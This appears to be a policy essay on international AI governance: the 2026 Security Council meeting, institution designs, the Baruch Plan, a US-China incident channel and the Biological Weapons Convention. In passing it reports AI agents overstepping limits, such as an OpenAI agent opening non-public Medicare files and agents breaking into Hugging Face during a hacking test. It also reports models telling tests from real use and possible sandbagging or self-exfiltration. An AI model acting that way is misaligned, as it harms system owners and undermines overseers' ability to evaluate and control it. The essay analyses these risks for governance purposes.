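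### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France called a Council meeting on AI for September 23, 2026, and invited AI developers, who asked for more regulation than the most powerful government present was willing to discuss.

Amodei warned of biological weapons and loss of control. He asked governments to agree on a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better methods for evaluation and verification, and a system for reporting serious incidents across borders. These requests are modest compared with the industry-wide slowdown he had called for earlier that month. He offered the Council a slowdown only at his own company. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports his promise that Anthropic would go as slowly as it needed to for each release to be safe.

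Altman was less specific, saying that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments had to shape those decisions. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both executives also asked the world to make sure no single company or country ends up with the power of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent". He wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A license would go further than Amodei's common tests, because a developer would need permission to proceed.

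The United States refused to consider any global authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that even dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He accepted that countries could share best practices and build up their own expertise, arguing that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". In MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he lists the US government's domestic work, including testing new models with the companies and coordinating repairs to software vulnerabilities. The United States had already rejected global governance of AI at the Council's debate in September 2025.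 Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that speakers at several meetings that month, including the debate, urged international mechanisms to control the technology.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a global framework with the UN as its main channel and more say for developing countries. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) also reports his calls for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for a crackdown on terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology, which evidently meant the United States and its allies, and insisted that every country may choose its own AI products. He also asked countries to encourage open-source AI, which is in tension with the crackdown because terrorists can download open-weight models too.

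Britain and France sided with the executives. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said that the international community must regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that governments could not leave the job to them. His *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) asks for rigorous testing of frontier models, for governments to be able to see what the companies are doing, and for stronger defenses against the misuse that testing will miss.

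RMF24 notes that the meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. China officially wants a global body and the United States does not, but the practical difference may be smaller. Fu asked for frameworks, coordination and a voice for poorer countries, none of which would require a Chinese company to stop a training run or admit a foreign inspector. China can easily support a strong UN role while an American veto makes one unlikely, and nobody will know how much China would accept until somebody offers it a specific text.

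### What the institution would do

*International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) suggests four bodies. Names and analogies such as "a CERN for AI" and "an IAEA for AI" hide the important question of what a body could make anybody do.

A body that only coordinates cannot force anyone to act, so governments agree to it easily. It might assemble the science, as Ho and colleagues' proposed Commission on Frontier AI would, or help governments settle on informal norms, which can take hold even while treaty talks are stuck. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who doubt that the model of the UN's climate panel will work for AI, because nearly two decades of international assessments came before that panel and because AI companies hold much of the data that scientists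 would need. The UN has nevertheless set up a scientific panel on AI.

Proposals for joint research differ greatly in scale. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would give researchers from many countries the computing power and model access to study safety together. It would not restrict anyone's AI development, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Some compute-cap proposals include a larger joint laboratory with a monopoly on training the most powerful models. Such a laboratory would end the race if everyone else stopped training these models, but it would need an inspectorate to check that they had.

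An inspectorate sends its own staff into companies and data centers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Rivals who distrust each other get the most reassurance from this but also take the most risk, because thorough tests of a model can require access to its internal workings, and an inspector with that access might steal what the company most wants to protect. American and Chinese companies would each expect the other country to try to place spies among the inspectors.

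The remaining choice is a body that inspects governments, not companies, and checks whether their regulators do their work properly. This is probably too weak by itself for self-improvement, since two governments that suspect each other of cheating will not trust each other's regulators. It looks like the best fit of the four for biology, where the aim is to leave no country with lax rules.

Recent trends also make it harder to create a new institution. According to *International AI Institutions*, governments increasingly extend existing bodies and norms to new problems instead of founding new organizations, and the United States has been moving from treaties toward nonbinding agreements.

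### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, work out in detail how a body could certify governments. The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to look after them.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
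3. The IAIO audits the country and certifies it if its oversight meets the standards.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also stop selling uncertified countries what AI developers need, such as specialized chips.
6. After some notice, a country must have these trade bans in its own law to be certified at all.

The last step makes the sanctions harder to evade. Under ordinary sanctions, each country is tempted to keep trading and let the others bear the cost, which weakens the sanctions. Under this scheme, a country that kept buying from a neighbor that had lost its certificate would lose its own certificate and its AI trade with every other member. A country that wanted to evade the rules would have to persuade many others to evade them at the same time.

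Parts of this already work in transport. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American regulators find that a country falls short, they can bar its airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits countries. It has no power to punish them, but other countries' ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that falls short.

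Trager and colleagues think that every kind of country has a reason to join. Countries with frontier companies would keep those companies' secrets at home, because only the national regulator would deal with the companies. Poorer countries could have the IAIO monitor companies for them, and would get help obtaining safe AI. The scheme could begin with a few willing countries and grow. It is more compatible with Kratsios's position than it sounds, because it depends on capable national regulators. He would certainly object, though, to the body that audits them.

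AI is harder to trace than aircraft, which carry registrations. A car part designed with an uncertified AI model looks like any other car part. Trager and colleagues point to techniques for marking digital files and to forestry, where auditors track certified wood from owner to owner because nobody can tell how it was grown by looking at it. Both approaches would require many firms to keep honest records. A published model is even harder to control, since people can download it without any trade that customs officers could stop.

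The scheme would also be weakest against self-improvement. The threat of losing a market puts pressure on a small country, but few governments would cut themselves off from American or Chinese models. The scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense, because they expect arms control to be slow and do not want civilian rules to wait for it. That is sensible, but a government could escape the standards by moving its automated research into the defense ministry.

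They hoped that governments would agree on the structure within six months of a summit. Three years later there is no such organization.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered handing a dangerous technology to a world authority once before. In June 1946, ten months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for nuclear energy to a new UN commission. He took most of it from a March report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of that report.

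Its central idea was international ownership. The report concluded that inspection would not be enough, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. An international authority would therefore own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would license and inspect the harmless ones. A country that ran its own enrichment plant would then be in violation, whatever the plant was for.

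Baruch added swift and certain penalties for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or an ally. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Each government had chosen the order that was safe for itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners and given up its own program while the Americans still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up the bomb before anyone could check for a Soviet weapons program, which did exist. In December the commission approved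 the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The case for ownership applies fairly well to self-improving AI. A large data center can train a medical model or a more capable AI researcher, and inspectors have the same trouble telling which. They would not need to tell if a joint authority were the only body allowed to run the largest data centers. However, the American government owned its nuclear program in 1946, while private companies own the leading AI models today and would fight to keep them. Ownership would not work at all for biology, because ordinary laboratories are too widespread for one authority to run.

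The dispute over who goes first also applies to AI. Amodei wants the democracies to keep advanced chips from China while everyone slows down, so China would have to accept controls while it is behind, as the Soviet Union would have under Baruch's plan. In 1946 only one side had the weapon, so there was no fair way to stop together. American and Chinese companies, however, both have capable models, and they could slow down at the same moment and in small matched steps. Verification is harder for AI, because observers can watch a country dismantle a bomb, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model.

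Britain's Yvette Cooper argued in July 2026 that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after Hiroshima and that the world must not wait for an equivalent from AI, according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). She is right about not waiting, but the history is more discouraging than she suggests. The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, and governments did not open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 1968. A catastrophe may start negotiations, but governments would still have to settle which of them must trust which others.

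### Where to begin

James Lewis, an American analyst of technology and security, thinks the UN is the wrong place to start. One obvious reason to agree is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observes that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams and that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The American position is a stronger reason, since the Council can do nothing that the United States vetoes. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, whom Borenstein and Peltz quote, says the UN is "not in the driver’s seat" but "hasn’t been kicked out of the car yet".

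Defenders of the UN can reply that China calls it the main channel and will treat any Western club as a hostile "small circle", and that a biological agreement would fail without most of the world in it. Both points are sound, but they bear more on which countries an agreement must eventually include than on which should start it. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, settled most of the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves and submitted identical drafts in 1967. Other countries then won some changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. That order looks the most promising for an agreement on self-improving systems. For biology, it makes more sense to begin with the Biological Weapons Convention, which most of the world has already joined.

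Others would put off any bargain with China until the democracies are safely ahead, as Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' access to them, and use its advantage to bring in other countries by offering them a share of the benefits. A country with a comfortable lead can also pause to test its systems without losing that lead. The argument has some merit, because chips are the democracies' best bargaining tool and it would be foolish to give them away before talks begin.

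But the leader has to slow down at some point, and nobody has said how large a lead is enough. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk, and in the same speech he promised not to stifle the technology's growth. If a big lead does not make the leader more cautious, racing for a bigger one only adds to the danger. Leads are also temporary. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead in AI at about six months.

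The most serious objection is that a world authority would itself be dangerous. Trump rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and though the phrase is a slogan, the underlying worry is reasonable. An institution that could halt AI development everywhere would need to monitor every large data center and decide who may use the world's most powerful technology. Voters could not remove its leaders, and if a government or faction captured it, no outside rival would be left to resist.

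The usual reply, which Altman and Amodei gave the Council, is that a single company or country might end up with that power if governments do nothing. Doing nothing is therefore risky too, but whether a world authority would be safe depends on what it owns. A joint laboratory with a monopoly on the best models would be a very tempting target for capture. A body that certifies national regulators has no models or chips to seize. The worst it could do is withhold a certificate unfairly, which is why Trager and colleagues want frontier countries, other countries and independent experts all on its board. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft falls in between, because its two members could each veto any use of it against themselves but could still agree to use it against everyone else.

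## Sharing evidence, testing models and warning of incidents

Before they agree on any limits on AI, governments can ask scientists for a common account of the risks, test models in comparable ways, and warn each other when a system does something dangerous. None of this obliges companies to slow down, so even governments that reject a world authority over AI have been willing to try parts of it.

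### A common account of the science

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Participating governments nominate advisers, but the writers decide its content. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

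The second edition bears on both biological weapons and self-improvement. It reports that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reports that models had become better at telling a test from real use. This makes test results a less reliable basis for a treaty, since a model might behave better when it is being tested.

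The United Nations General Assembly created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. They are to summarize existing research in an annual report for a new UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting with the July 2026 session in Geneva. Their mandate excludes military AI.

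It also required the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore estimate how much training compute a dangerous capability requires and what a cap at various levels would probably achieve, but it may not tell governments to adopt a cap. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations either. This is meant to let governments with opposite policies accept the same facts. So far it has not persuaded the United States, which voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026 (117 to 2) and withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report.

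A more serious weakness is that neither group can make a company hand over data, so both will learn only what companies choose to publish about self-improvement. Governments could fix this by requiring developers to send the panel their unpublished figures, without giving it any power to recommend policy.

### Testing the same model in different countries

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. These institutes are public bodies that test AI models. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name.

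Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Although these are easy to test, the institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second exercise, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. So did the AI models used to grade the answers, which sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The institutes said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not what the agents could do.

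Some disagreement between testers is just chance. Suppose two institutes each write 100 questions of the same difficulty, and a model can answer half of all such questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 7 points. The institutes' results will differ by more than that about a third of the time, even if both do everything right. If an agreement required a pause at a score of 50%, the institutes would reach opposite verdicts on this model about half the time. Longer tests would make opposite verdicts less likely, except for models whose true score is very close to the threshold. Using the same questions would also help, but the institutes would have to share them with each other.

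Tests of biological weapons knowledge are hard to share. A good test asks about the steps that attackers find difficult, and its answer key explains how to get past them. Some of the best questions draw on classified work. Leaked questions also end up in training data, and a model can then score well from memory. None of the network's first three exercises covered biological weapons, although the American and British institutes tested biological abilities in their joint 2024 evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

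Partners can still tell each other what kinds of task they used, how many, how human experts did on them, and what the model scored. An institute could also keep its questions secret and run them on a model hosted by a company in another country. The company would have to promise not to record the questions, which is a reasonable request between allies. American and Chinese testers could probably only compare methods, because each side's questions might reveal what its weapons experts know.

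Access also limits what a tester can conclude. Someone with an ordinary customer account tests the model together with its filters, so a refusal doesn't reveal what the model knows. To find that out, the tester needs an unfiltered version, like the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The tester also needs the tools a capable user would have, such as web search and the ability to run code, and enough computing power to let the model work on a problem for days. To check whether a model is doing badly on purpose, the tester also needs records of its reasoning and permission to train it further. Tests for automated research also have to cover unreleased models, which is one reason for proposals to put evaluators inside the companies.

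All this work takes money. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in Delo, note that American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one, yet the main American testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Lee and Hedlin think the White House expects American companies to do most of the testing themselves. If they did, other governments would have to take the results on trust.

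### The channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024 but did not go on to meet regularly. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

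Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit later that month. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". (SI is Trump's preferred name for AI.) China's statement is much the same but uses the term AI. A Chinese spokesman said afterwards that his government was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

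The two governments have not explained how the channel will work. La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026) reports that the United States has not disclosed which events count, who is responsible or how fast anyone must respond. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Trump also ruled out much openness, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

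Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming talks in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

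Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither leader announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change of tone for a president who had mostly treated regulation as a benefit to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, VOA reports, so either government could later deny it or interpret it narrowly.

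It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Korea Times understood it to mean the Shenzhen summit, in which case the leaders only just kept the promise. But United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate dialogue for November 27, and a November 24 caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. A meeting of officials matters more than an hour of talks between the presidents, because officials would have to write the definitions that the September agreement left out.

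The dialogue is also in doubt because the two governments are preparing it through their trade consultations, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too, when the two governments trust each other least. A military channel might last longer. The two armed forces held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. They could add AI incidents to the agenda of those meetings.

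### Hotlines, risk centers and Chernobyl

War on the Rocks calls the new channel a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Rivals can often agree on such measures when they cannot agree on arms control, because the measures do not change the balance of power and have no means of enforcement.

The best-known example is the teleprinter hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviets from misjudging American actions. The leaders on each side decided what to send, if anything.

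In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle routine notices as well as emergencies. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the launch and impact areas. The staff don't have to judge whether a launch is important enough to report. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber incidents.

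The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer model for AI, because it deals with accidents instead of military moves. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments finished the convention within five months. It requires a country to give notice "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. Each country can decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

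| Arrangement | What triggers a message | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision | None | The other leader | Anything |
| Risk reduction centers, for missile tests | A planned launch | 24 hours before | The center in the other capital | Date, launch area, impact area |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A release that may cross a border and affect safety | "Forthwith" | Countries at risk and the IAEA | Time, place, nature, likely spread |
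| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

So far, the US-China channel looks most like the 1963 hotline. A hotline is useful when leaders already know there is a crisis, so it is much less useful for an AI incident, which a government may not know about.

### What a notification rule would have to define

An OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia is a good test case for incident reporting. On June 18, 2026, the agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

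A drafter would first have to decide whether this incident counts. It would fall well short if the rule required death or serious damage, as many proposals do. California's law on frontier AI requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not cover an agent that read some files. The incident would clearly count if the rule covered any unauthorized access to a foreign government's system, which seems better for a channel between rivals. A foreign agent inside a government computer looks like espionage however little it does there, and the channel exists to prevent that kind of misreading.

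A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can shorten only part of the delay. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. OpenAI would have missed that deadline whichever day in August it found out. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been on time if it found out on August 26 or later. But at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything, and only a duty to monitor agents and search their records would have shortened that period.

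OpenAI notified the Australian government directly, which is quick and may be enough between friendly countries. An American company that found its agent in a Chinese ministry's computers would be in a much more awkward position, because it would be admitting to a foreign power something its own government might want to handle. Sending the notice through the US government would be slower, but China could then treat it as an official assurance. The nuclear convention requires each country to name a contact point that is always available, and an AI rule could do the same.

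The notice would have to cover what the agent did, when, to which system, and whether the company has stopped it. The receiving government will most want to know whether the intrusion was deliberate, and a bare denial would be weak evidence because a spy agency would issue the same one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an attack was not under way. The sending government could include evidence the victim can check, such as the agent's network addresses and a log of its actions, which should match the victim's own records. Such a log could reveal how capable the agent is or how to exploit the victim's weaknesses, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on a minimum version.

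The victim of an AI incident can find out about it before the developer does, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents broke into the platform between July 11 and 13 during a test of their hacking abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

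Both companies are based in the United States, so a rule that applied only to incidents across borders might have missed the more alarming of the two cases. The victim also announced the attack four days before the developer could explain it. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, the Chinese government could have asked the US government about the attack through the new channel during those four days, and the US government would have had no answer. A good rule would therefore let victims send notices too, and require developers to check quickly whether their own systems were involved.

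Chinese companies have had smaller incidents. In October, outside investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the same article that Chinese labs are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputation abroad. American labs presumably share that fear, but they have published more.

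For biology, it would make more sense to notify other governments about a stolen model with dangerous biological abilities, or a method that defeats several companies' safeguards, than about individual users. Passing users' details to foreign governments would expose scientists who may be innocent, and could spread information that a company had tried to withhold. For self-improvement, the equivalent incident would be an agent copying itself out of a company's control or tampering with the training of its successor, even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

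### Whether the channel will have anything to carry

Lee and Hedlin think both governments have skipped a step. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The accord that the leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to tell a regulator and sets no reporting deadlines. A government task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

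China has the opposite difficulty. Its government can demand almost anything from its technology companies but divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission and several others. Some of these agencies lack technical staff, and many of the people who could judge an incident work at private institutes that have no right to see a company's models or logs. So a message from Washington might reach an official who could not check whether it was true.

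This is a strong objection, because two governments that do not know what their own companies' agents are doing would mostly use a hotline to ask each other questions. The nuclear convention has less of this problem because governments already license and inspect reactors, and neighboring countries can detect radiation themselves.

Defenders of the channel can reply that it is worth having before there is much to communicate. The 1963 hotline eventually led to the 1987 centers, which were still operating in 2013 when the two countries needed somewhere to send cyber warnings. President Obama used the hotline on October 31, 2016, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Agreeing on who answers the phone is also easier in a calm period than during an attack. Once there is a pattern of notices, War on the Rocks argues, a departure from it can itself be an early warning.

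The record is mixed, though. Obama's warning came eight days before the vote, and nobody knows how much it achieved. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European confidence-building agreement. That year, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

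The channel is still worth building, since it costs little and a misunderstood attack could do great harm. But it will be much more useful once companies have to report to their own governments, which each government can require without the other's agreement.

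## Repairing the ban on biological weapons

Governments have no treaty on self-improving AI, but they do have one on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 members. Its ban is extremely broad, but the treaty makes no one responsible for finding out who is violating it.

### What the convention forbids

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. The article does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, but members agreed in 1996 that the convention bans it too.

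The article restricts germs according to why someone holds them, and contains no list of forbidden ones. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria, and an army may keep some to test its protective equipment, but neither may grow them to fill a bomb. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who follows the treaty's meetings, calls this rule the general purpose criterion. The convention forbids everything relevant to it unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A list would have gone out of date and got in the way of medicine, though it would have been easier to apply.

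This is why the convention already covers weapons designed with AI. Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus designed by a model is covered just like one that evolved in a bat. Lewis (2026) notes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that researchers have used AI to design new viruses, which attack only bacteria such as E. coli. That work is legal because its purpose is peaceful. If somebody used the same method to make a virus for attacking people, the convention would forbid it without amendment.

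The BWC binds only governments, so Article IV requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the same activities by anyone on its territory or under its control. Each government chooses its own measures and nobody audits them, so some countries have detailed criminal laws and licensing while others have very little. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required every UN member, including those outside the BWC, to outlaw such weapons in private hands.

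### Why nobody inspects

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. Britain was already proposing to deal with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and Western governments did not insist. They doubted that germs were of much military use and saw no practical way to inspect for them, and the United States was giving up its own weapons anyway, so they saw little to lose in a treaty without inspections.

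A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Only Russia has ever made such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes Russia's campaign about those laboratories as disinformation and calls the convention a "gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings".

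The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time the treaty came into force, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, ran much of the program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and more than 60 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States did not believe this explanation but could not disprove it.

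Proof came mostly from people who had worked in the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts offered explanations for all of it. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Russia agreed that year to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and foreign experts never got into the Russian military laboratories.

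### The protocol that failed

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including satellite monitoring, surveys of scientific publications, government declarations, sampling and visits. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. For example, inspectors learn more from a visit if they can compare what they find with a declaration.

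Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 the draft ran to more than 200 pages. It would have required members to declare facilities such as biodefense programs, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organization would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, helped clear up doubts about others and investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that editing could not fix it. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheater, who could leave a secret site out of the declaration or clean up before a visit. They also thought that it would expose American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets, and that other countries would use it to attack export controls.

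Supporters of the protocol argued that it would make cheating harder, not that it would catch every cheater. A cheater would need a cover story that held up year after year, and any undeclared site that was discovered would itself be a violation. The draft also let hosts shield sensitive information during a visit. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat support both sides, because inspectors noticed the suspicious equipment but could not make anybody admit what it was for.

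Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small production plant from commercial parts. Officials said they were studying threats to defend against them. That was probably true, but they would hardly have believed Iran if it had given the same explanation.

The American criticisms were mostly fair, but the United States had no better way to check compliance. Lentzos (2025) notes in *Statement on Biological Weapons* that the convention still has no formal verification mechanism half a century after it took effect.

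### What the chemical treaty has

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). It too bans weapons by purpose, but it also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments and companies declare and where inspectors look. Making a chemical as a weapon is illegal even if the chemical is on no list.

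Members declare their production of listed chemicals every year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit a selection of roughly 200 plants a year to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making anything more dangerous. The OPCW has about 500 staff and a budget of around 80 million euros a year, while the BWC has a support unit of about four people.

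Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, though it can cover equipment or papers unrelated to the complaint. Only a three-quarters vote of the organization's 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. (The superintelligence treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues instead requires consensus before an inspection can start.) No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

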